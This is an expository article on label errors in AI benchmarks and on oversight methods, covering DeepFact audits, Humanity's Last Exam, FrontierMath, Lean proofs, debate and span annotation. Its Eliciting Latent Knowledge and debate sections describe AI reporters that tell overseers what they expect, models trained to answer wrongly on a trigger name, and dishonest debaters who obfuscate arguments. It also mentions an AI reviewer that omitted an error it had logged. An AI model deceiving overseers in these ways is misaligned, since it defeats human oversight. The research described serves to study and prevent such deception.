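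Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a larger trial at the *BMJ*, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They disguised three published reports of clinical trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Some referees attended a day of training, some worked through a self-taught package and the rest had no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the data from 607 referees in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. On average, the referees reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in one paper, 2.71 in another and 3.0 in the last, or 29% to 33%.

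Trained referees found about three major errors in the paper they reviewed a few months after training, compared with 2.13 for untrained referees, but the advantage was no longer clear six months later. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence on health care, also concluded that training may slightly improve referees' ability to detect errors.

These figures are much lower than the 53–72% in DeepFact, but they aren't directly comparable because the specialists had to give a verdict on each claim, while referees wrote free comments and could stop whenever they liked. One referee who had received the paper with eight errors recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education listing three fatal flaws and offering to look further if the editors wished. An experimenter counting errors would have recorded three, even if the referee could have found more.

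Stopping early can't explain all the misses. In the *BMJ* trial, referees most often reported biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients or clinics to groups. Over 60% of the referees who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection did, even though they had not found enough to reject the paper and so had no reason to stop looking.

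Because the trial used altered versions of published articles, some referees found the originals while searching for related literature. They either assumed the paper must be good, or realised that someone had corrupted it and looked harder.

### Planting errors for models to find

Researchers now also use planted errors to test AI reviewers. *ProReviewer* (2026) compared several systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in its review 27% of the time, close to the referees' rate, though the papers and errors were different. In some of the misses, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

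The difficulty of such a test depends on how the errors are made. *FLAWS* (2025) had language models identify a paper's main claims and plant an error that undermines one of them, changing several passages if necessary to keep the paper consistent. In 713 cases, the best model identified the error 39.1% of the time, even with ten guesses. DeepFact altered single sentences, which may leave the rest of the report contradicting them. Such errors can be easier to find than ones the agent made itself and repeated throughout the report.

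Planted errors also cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by copying the errors of real research agents. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) did something similar for human mistakes, using published correction articles to choose the kinds of error to create. Neither approach covers errors that nobody has noticed yet, which are likely to be the hardest.

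### Letting an agent object to the labels

Huang and colleagues next asked whether specialists do better when they judge someone else's argument. They call their procedure Audit-then-Score. It treats the labels as a draft that an AI agent can challenge:

1. The agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with reasons and evidence.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, a specialist compares its reasons with those behind the label.
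3. If the agent has the stronger evidence, the specialist changes the label, and the new reasons replace the old ones.
4. The researchers then score the agent against the revised labels.

They repeated this with three increasingly capable agents. The first used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and was built with SmolAgents, an open-source toolkit. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own verification agent, one using GPT-4.1 and the other GPT-5. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and then asks follow-up questions about details that a summary might omit. If the evidence still isn't enough, it searches once more. The specialists didn't know which agents were good, and Huang and colleagues told them that their own labels and the agents' verdicts both contained mistakes.

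| Stage | Claims the specialists worked on | Share of their time | Test claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% (87) |
| Auditing SmolAgents | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% (115) |
| Auditing DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% (122) |
| Auditing DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% (130) |

Fewer claims needed attention each time, and each claim took less time. Auditing SmolAgents took a little over half as long per claim as the first pass, and the later audits took about 30% as long. The three audits together took 34.5% of the specialists' time. DeepFact-Eval's fees with GPT-4.1 were an estimated $1.16 per claim.

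A surprisingly high number of labels, 361 of 621, were in dispute during the first audit. This is probably partly because the same SmolAgents system had been the automatic checker that favoured doubtful claims for selection, so the sample contained many claims it objected to.

### Who corrected whom

Huang and colleagues tracked every test claim through the first audit. They published percentages, which convert to these counts:

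| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

SmolAgents alone judged 104 claims correctly (73%), compared with 87 for the specialists before the audit. During the audit, the specialists accepted 32 of SmolAgents' 40 valid objections and rejected 19 of its 23 mistaken ones, which raised their total to 115.

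As in the study by Si and colleagues, the agent's reasons made people less accurate when the agent was wrong. The specialists' accuracy fell from 59% to 49% on the 39 claims the agent got wrong, and rose from 62% to 92% on the 104 it got right. Si and colleagues' crowdworkers dropped to 35% after reading a wrong explanation, so either the specialists were harder to mislead or SmolAgents was less convincing than GPT-3.5.

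Like the relabelling of older benchmarks, the procedure covers only disputed claims, so this audit did not review the 16 that both got wrong. Those 16 made up more than half of the 28 errors left afterwards. Later agents must have disputed some of them, since only 13 errors remained at the end.

The table doesn't show whether the specialists became better judges or just more suspicious. At most 23 of the 63 disputes involved sound claims, so a specialist who marked every disputed claim as unsupported would have been right at least 40 times. If planted errors were as common among the disputes as in the whole test set, that specialist would have been right about 53 times, compared with 51 for the real specialists.

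Even so, the audits improved recall. However they judged the sound claims, the specialists caught at most 87 of the 120 planted errors on their own and at least 107 by the end, a gain of at least 17 percentage points. Flagging every claim would have scored 120, and their final score was 130, so they must have correctly passed at least 10 of the 23 sound claims. A separate score for those 23 claims would show whether the gain in recall came with more false alarms.

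### The missing comparison group

The same specialists returned to the same claims up to three times. They knew the literature better each time, which Huang and colleagues cite as one reason the later audits were quicker. This familiarity may also have made the specialists more accurate, regardless of the agent's arguments. Knowing that a label is disputed is also a useful hint, particularly on a test set where most claims are false. The study can't separate these effects because it had no group that rechecked its labels without an agent.

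The *BMJ* trial shows why a control group is useful. Referees in that group, who received no training, found an average of 2.13 major errors in the second paper and 2.71 in the third. If the researchers had trained everyone between those two papers, they might have credited the training with an improvement of about a quarter.

Part of the missing comparison would take little work. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numerical claims in papers by AI agents, one annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels. The researchers had shuffled and renamed the claims to make them harder to recognise. A similar exercise in DeepFact would show how many labels a specialist changes without prompting. Researchers could also split the disputed claims at random, show the specialist the agent's reasons for one half, and ask only for a second look at the other half.

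Huang and colleagues tested whether the gain depends on how many disputes the specialists review. They used the recorded decisions to simulate audits of a random share of the disputes in each round. Final accuracy was 76.2% when a quarter were audited, 85.3% for half, and 89.5% for three quarters, compared with 90.9% for all of them. A team with a small budget could therefore skip a quarter of the disputes and lose little accuracy. But the specialists made the recorded decisions after reading the agent's reasons, so the simulation can't show what they would have decided without seeing those reasons.

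The specialists also relabelled the ordinary claims about a month after the audits, with the agents' verdicts and reasons available to them. They gave the same verdict as before 92.7% of the time. This is evidence that the labels are fairly stable, but the same person reading the same arguments can repeat the same mistake.

Five specialists are also too few to tell us much about specialists in general. Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 15 reports and estimated the gain from the last audit at 4.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9. The table's scores differ by 5.6 points, well within that interval. But each specialist checked three reports, and the interval would probably be wider if it allowed for differences between specialists.

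### When agents audit agents

Huang and colleagues then took the specialists out of the process. Each of the three agents checked the claims alone, then read another agent's verdicts and reasons and chose between those and its own. In every pairing, the result was more accurate on the test claims than the audited agent had been alone. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval audited each other, the result was more accurate than either version alone.

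It made little difference whether a stronger agent audited a weaker one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues infer that the quality of the evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's judgement does. In their view, an audit can combine what two agents have found, but only a better searcher can add new evidence. This seems plausible, since both auditors in a pair choose between the same two answers, supported by the same evidence.

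These tests also offer some support for the human results. Agents don't gain months of familiarity with a topic between rounds, and two sets of evidence still seem to be better than one. But the team didn't compare the audits with running one agent twice, and the test claims were again mostly planted errors. Two of the agents used GPT-4.1 and two used the same search procedure, so they probably shared some mistakes that no audit between them would expose. The results are therefore weak support for replacing specialists with agents on claims whose answers nobody knows in advance.

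### Benchmarks that change with the models

Huang and colleagues plan to let agents handle most future updates to the labels, with specialists checking occasionally. The benchmark could therefore drift towards the models it scores. Each accepted objection brings the labels closer to the judgments of the agent that raised it, and an auditor built on a similar model may favour that agent's style of argument.

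DeepFact-Eval had an advantage on the finished benchmark because it had been allowed to challenge the labels, while the research agent GPT-Researcher had not. With both using GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% and GPT-Researcher, the best competing system, scored 69.1%. The advantage probably doesn't explain the whole 14-point gap, because specialists decided each dispute and kept some labels that went against DeepFact-Eval. For example, it accepted a sentence that listed Natural Questions among question sets requiring several steps of reasoning, but the specialist's label remained "contradictory" because most questions in that set need only one. Huang and colleagues also report that no competitor beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test claims, whose answers the audits couldn't change.

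The team proposes recording the changes in every version of the benchmark and requiring researchers to report which version they used. Specialists would re-audit the labels once agents have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, or about 31 of the 621 test claims. The maintainers would also monitor accuracy on the hidden test claims for signs of deterioration.

That last check could miss a benchmark's drift towards rejecting everything. With 120 planted errors and only 23 sound claims, rejecting every claim would still score 84%, well above what the specialists managed unaided. Equal numbers of sound and false test claims would make this drift much easier to see. The sound claims should also include some that are hard to verify, since an overly suspicious agent is most likely to reject those.

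To save money, Huang and colleagues will audit only agents that score higher on the test claims than the current labels do. The labels are now right on 130 of 143 claims, so an agent scoring 85% would not be audited, even if it were right about several of the 13 claims the labels get wrong. A weaker agent that searches differently could be more useful than a slightly stronger one that searches the same way as earlier agents. Requiring a specialist and an agent to agree before any label is changed would be stricter, but in the team's test it hardly affected the final accuracy (90.2% instead of 90.9%).

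Leaving labels fixed also causes problems, because errors in them go uncorrected. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on 200 sentences that specialists in *ExpertQA* had called definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and it contradicted 90 of those labels. They set aside 14 of the 90 sentences because they made no checkable claim, and gave 30 of the remaining 76 to other specialists, who saw neither verdict. These specialists agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. They were allowed to use language models, which may have led them to the same evidence as the agent, and nobody rechecked the 110 labels it had agreed with. Still, this is a poor result for labels the original specialists had been certain about.

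Some labels also go out of date. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, marks it as true that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. An earlier study supports this claim, but Huang and colleagues point to newer research with longer follow-up that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A revisable benchmark could record the change and the reasons for it. But the newer research covers a broader range of illnesses than the serious events in the claim, so an auditor who simply preferred the latest paper could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

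## Answers beyond what annotators know

In benchmarks of expert questions, a specialist writes the answer key before any model sees the question, which reverses the usual order of annotation. Scoring then only requires comparing the model's answer with the key. A wrong key is a bigger danger here than in the question-answering studies, because few people can spot a wrong answer to a very hard question. Since 2025, auditors have found errors in a large share of the questions in two well-known benchmarks of this kind.

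### How wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions on over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

Contributors first had to try each question on leading models of the time. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers, who had graduate degrees in the relevant fields. The organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

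This filter can let through questions with wrong answer keys, even easy ones, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. The real figure is unknown, and contributors may have tried some questions several times, but a small error rate among submissions can become a large one among the questions that pass.

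A later step may have had a similar effect. To keep out questions that a web search could answer, the organisers looked for those that models answered correctly only with a search tool, then removed the ones whose answers were easy to find. This step is more likely to remove a question whose answer key agrees with published sources than one whose key contradicts them.

### The audit and the reply

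In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human review and AI analysis. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, a synthetic element. Laboratories have made only a handful of its atoms, which lasted less than a millisecond, and chemists expect it would be a solid at room temperature.

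Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. They had run two audits of 200 questions each, removing or revising doubtful questions after the first. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the whole benchmark, or about 385 questions, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. The rate was about 18% on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions.

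Most of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from different ways of combining reviewers' verdicts. When Phan and colleagues counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer objected, their rate rose from 18% to 25%. They argue for several reviewers and a reply from the question's author, because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' unpublished experiments, which a literature search can't confirm.

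That is a good reason to hear from the author, but authors also have a stake in the answer. An author who won a prize for a question may defend it persuasively, and the other reviewers may know too little about the topic to challenge the argument. The organisers also told reviewers that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which isn't necessarily fully correct. A question can therefore pass their review and fail FutureHouse's without anyone having made a mistake.

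### Corrected versions

FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and Phan and colleagues announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. The most extensive revision was *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They had outside specialists judge each question, answer and explanation, compared the answer key with eight attempts by leading models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

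Many revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so more than 27% of the benchmark was sound. Zhai and colleagues don't give the share of questions whose wording or answer they changed, but it can be calculated from the model scores they report. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on all the text-only questions and 38.04 on the changed ones, so about 26% of the text-only questions must have been changed. The same calculation gives the same figure for four other models, and 24% and 29% for two more.

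| Model | All questions, original → corrected | Changed questions, original → corrected | Unchanged questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 19% → 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 20% → 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 14% → 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 14% → 48% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 8% → 43% | 24% |

The order of the models stayed the same, although GPT-5.2's gap to Gemini narrowed from 7 points to 5.

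The last two columns show that most models did better on the corrected questions than on those that had been sound all along, and Grok did almost twice as well. Zhai and colleagues don't discuss this difference. The original filter may explain it. Models of 2024 could already answer the easy questions, so an easy question was usually included only if its key was wrong, and correcting the key leaves an easy question. But the revisers also used models to propose corrections, which may have pulled the new answers towards the answers models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, as in the earlier relabelling studies, but the design, like most of the earlier ones, can't show whether the experts accepted suggestions for being right or for being persuasive.

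Some corrections depend on whether a question is about theory or practice. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. One question asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had watched the program run might prefer the original.

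Wrong keys also distort calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, which researchers use as a sign of hallucination. Phan and colleagues had each model state its confidence and found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. If the key is wrong, a confident correct answer looks like a hallucination. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Over all questions, it fell only from 45 to 36, so most of the overconfidence was real.

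The revisers couldn't settle the 689 uncertain questions with their expertise. Among the questions that failed the first check, about two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain. In mathematics and biology, reviewers could usually reach a verdict, and more than a third of the answers were wrong.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of research-style mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Models submit a short program that returns the answer, often a single number, so scoring is automatic.

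Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem. Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, which found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, after human review, the June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

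If the 42% is right and the second reviewers were looking for the same kinds of error, they caught only about one in eight, which is close to the recall of the medical professionals who checked chatbot answers. The earlier reviewers were experts too, but reading a solution is different from solving the problem afresh, and a mathematician with limited time may follow the author's reasoning into the same mistake. A sample of second reviews therefore gives a good estimate of the error rate only if the reviewers can find the errors.

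*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar, though it describes its before-and-after comparison as rough. GPT-5.5's reported score on Tier 4, the hardest part, rose from about 35% to 72.5%, which works out to about 17 of 48 private problems before and about 30 of 41 after. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in this tier, so the corrections can explain the rise only if GPT-5.5 had failed nearly all 12 before correction and solved nearly all of them afterward. That is possible if the AI review mostly found errors where models' answers differed from the key. Different settings between the two runs could also explain part of the rise.

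A similar ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but as a measure of how much research mathematics a model could do in early 2026, the scores were too low by perhaps half.

### Results without an answer key

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the claims concern questions that mathematicians hadn't answered, so there was no answer key to check them against.

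The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch reporting cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only what people found in one day in a collection that would take specialists months to read.

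News reports even differ on whether anyone independent has confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group hasn't endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, since nobody could have refereed hundreds of research papers in so little time.

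Specialists can grade such work in smaller amounts. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In a later test, reviewers graded each AI answer, and Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* describes a wide range of results. Some proofs were correct and new, while others were correct but clumsy. Reviewers thought some answers were publishable after minor revisions to fix mathematical errors or poor citations. Even in mathematics, then, people who read a proof may find degrees of correctness.

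### What a machine-checked proof settles

Some of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author states the theorem formally and writes a proof in steps small enough for a program to check against the rules of logic. If any step doesn't follow, the check fails. The program checks only the logic, so confident wording, fatigue and haste don't affect the result.

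About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each of the 372 families has one main result, more than 200 main results have no Lean version. OpenAI had set a higher standard in August, when it released ten results with complete Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) notes that they contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step.

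A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person formalising it forgets "greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample, and the program will correctly accept a disproof of this different statement that is only a few lines long.

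The opposite mistake is harder to spot. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. For example, one could formally prove that all even primes greater than 2 have any given property, because there are no such numbers. Definitions can cause the same trouble when a statement uses the right word, such as "smooth", for a condition defined too weakly.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that depends on this check. It contains 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and a model gets credit only for a proof or disproof written in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of the statements. Epoch had AI write the other 18, and says that errors may remain because its staff aren't Lean experts. When a model disproves a statement by finding a counterexample, as GPT-6 Astra did for one of the two problems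 it solved, mathematicians should first check that the counterexample also answers the original question.

To trust a result proved in Lean, a mathematician needs to read only its statement and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than refereeing a proof. A formal version of an earlier OpenAI result, whose written proof took 18 pages, ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked. A mathematician can trust the result without reading those lines. Definitions from the shared library are safer than new ones because more people have examined and used them.

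As a label, a Lean proof is much stronger than an expert's verdict but covers less. It doesn't establish that a result is new or important, or that the accompanying manuscript explains it correctly. Lean also can't check a statement about drug doses or the cause of a war, because such claims don't follow from any agreed axioms.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People will have to keep labeling the answers to most questions, even if a model has better information about the answer than they do. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit AI safety group, explains why this is a problem for training.

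"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks normal, so a person who sees only the footage will say that the diamond is safe. The AI's internal calculations may still represent the theft, because the AI must account for how the picture got there.

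The researchers want to train a "reporter", a component that reads those internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They have people label many cases by watching the footage and reward the reporter for matching the labels. Two very different reporters could do well:

- A direct translator works out what the AI's calculations represent and puts it into words.
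- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and says that.

Write $k(x)$ for the translator's answer in case $x$ and $h(x)$ for the answer a person would give. Assume that the AI's information is correct and that both reporters work perfectly. Since the labels are $h(x)$, the training errors are

$$\text{translator: } P\big(k(x) \neq h(x)\big), \qquad \text{simulator: } 0$$

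In this idealised setting, no set of human labels favours the translator over the simulator. If people are right in every training case, the two reporters score equally, and the labels can't show which one the training has produced. If people are wrong in some cases, the simulator scores higher. For example, if an answer key is wrong for 15% of questions, a model that always gave the right answer would match the key 85% of the time, while one that predicted the key would match it every time.

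Researchers could improve the labels by giving people more cameras, more time or AI assistants. Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept that this helps, but the simulator could then imitate the better-informed person, and the two reporters would still differ wherever that person would be fooled. They also consider penalising complicated or slow reporters, in the hope that translating is easier than simulating a person, but say this may fail if the AI represents the world in concepts very unlike ours, because translation would then be harder.

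The argument is deliberately about the worst case. Training on labels isn't guaranteed to produce a translator, but that doesn't mean a simulator is likely. A real model may represent true and false statements simply enough that a reporter learns to translate first. Real training also never reaches zero error. In early 2022, the center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. It gave prizes to 32 of them for useful ideas but didn't consider the problem solved.

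One later attempt dispenses with human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched a model's internal activity for a signal that behaves as truth should. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. If $p^+$ is the probability read off for the statement and $p^-$ for its negation, their method minimises

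$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where the second term rules out the lazy answer of 0.5 for both. Across six models and ten datasets, the signal was on average 4 points more accurate than the models' own answers. But truth isn't the only thing that behaves this way. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) showed that many other features satisfy the same condition, including what a character mentioned in the text believes. When the researchers added such a character's opinion to the prompt, the method often found the opinion instead of the truth.

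Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested a version in which they knew what the model had learned. They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the accuracy gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the classifiers. This is encouraging for the optimistic view, but a model that learned to imitate mistaken annotators, rather than to give wrong answers on a cue, might represent the truth less clearly, or not at all.

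### Help from critiques and debate

Another approach is to have a model help annotators see what they would otherwise miss. To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judges don't, so they usually withhold information from the judges.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The team also found signs that models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques, which is a practical form of the reporter problem.

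McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, extended this to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors planted bugs in programs and described them to give the critic model examples to learn from. On programs with natural errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training answers that annotators had rated flawless. But it also invented bugs. Teams of a person and the critic invented fewer than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

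A single critic can mislead a judge who has no way to check it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each can point out the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Training debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the true side was easier to argue.

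The setting helped because a program marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story, so judges had some evidence that neither side could fake. In an earlier experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each side of a question about a long text. The arguments did not improve accuracy, but extracts that a person had selected from the text did. Judges may therefore benefit more from reliable evidence than from good arguments.

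*Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study of fact-checking by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had similar results. Help from an AI assistant made people more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In DeepFact, an agent's explanations also misled some of the PhD specialists.

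Debate has also had mixed results on questions where judges already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among sceptics, who had more to correct. Even with debate, the human judges were right only about 70% of the time.

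A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that the opponent knows it must contain a flaw but can't find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose that one side break a claim into smaller ones and the other estimate how likely each of these is. They prove that an honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than the opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Long written proofs seem unlikely to meet that condition, since a proof with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, has only a 37% chance of being right as a whole.

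## Majority votes and labels that keep disagreement

When annotators disagree about a claim, researchers usually settle on one verdict and leave the votes out of the published dataset, so its users cannot tell a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote. Some researchers keep the votes instead, because the split may be informative.

### Marking wrong characters in 14 languages

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition for programs that find hallucinations in 14 languages. It drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams. The organisers wrote questions that particular Wikipedia pages could answer, had language models answer them without the pages, and picked fluent answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. Several annotators, who could consult any Wikipedia page, then marked the spans that were wrong in each answer.

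The dataset gives each stretch of text a soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked it, and a hard label, which is the majority verdict. Suppose an answer says that the Sydney Opera House "opened in May 1978", when it opened in October 1973. Two of five annotators mark "May 1978", two mark only "1978", and one marks "in May 1978".

| Text | Marked by | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
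| "in " | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | not marked |
| "May " | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | wrong |
| "1978" | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | wrong |

Each label has its own score. For the hard labels, the organisers divide the number of characters that both the detector and the majority marked by the number that at least one of them marked. This is called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap M|}{|D \cup M|}$$

where $D$ is the set of characters the detector marked and $M$ the set the majority marked. A detector that marks only "1978" shares four characters with the majority's eight and scores 4/8 = 0.5, although two of the five annotators marked exactly the same thing.

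For the soft labels, the organisers compute the rank correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. In the example, a detector gets a perfect score if it gives the year a higher probability than the month, the month a higher one than "in", and all other characters the same, still lower probability. Only the order counts, so probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for "in", the month and the year would score as well as 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A detector can therefore get a perfect score without accurately predicting what share of annotators marked each character.

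Vazquez and colleagues also used intersection over union to measure agreement between annotators. On the test data it ranged from 0.49 for English to 0.87 for Italian, with Spanish and Chinese also at the lower end. Like F1 for spans, these figures don't correct for chance, so they can't be compared with kappa. They also mix disagreement about facts with disagreement about span boundaries. The five annotators in the example all think the date is wrong, yet their average pairwise overlap is only 0.62. The English score may therefore understate how much annotators agree about which facts are wrong. The languages had different annotators and different answers, so the ranking is weak evidence about the languages themselves.

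### Rewriting the answer instead of marking it

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to correct the 150 Chinese test answers directly. Word-processing software recorded every change, and the researchers counted deleted text as hallucinated. They reasoned that people read more carefully when they have to produce a correct answer than when they scan for errors. They also wanted to avoid odd boundaries. In one case, the original labels covered only the first two characters of the Chinese word for "producer".

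Forty participants each rewrote 15 answers, spending about four minutes on each. Half could search Google and half could consult GPT-4o. Each answer had four rewritten versions. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that enough annotators marked or deleted.

| Share of annotators required | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

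Raw agreement on each token, averaged over answers, was 0.756 for rewriting (the paper gives 79.6% elsewhere) and 0.462 for marking spans. The second figure is lower than if two people had marked text at random but equally often, since they would agree at least half the time. Agreement this low suggests that some of the original annotators marked most of an answer while others marked very little.

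More deleted text doesn't necessarily mean more errors found. In one example, the model's answer gave *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film as a director and included a sentence about the film winning the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The participant changed the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true and had to be deleted only because it no longer fitted the corrected answer. An annotator marking spans might reasonably have left it unmarked.

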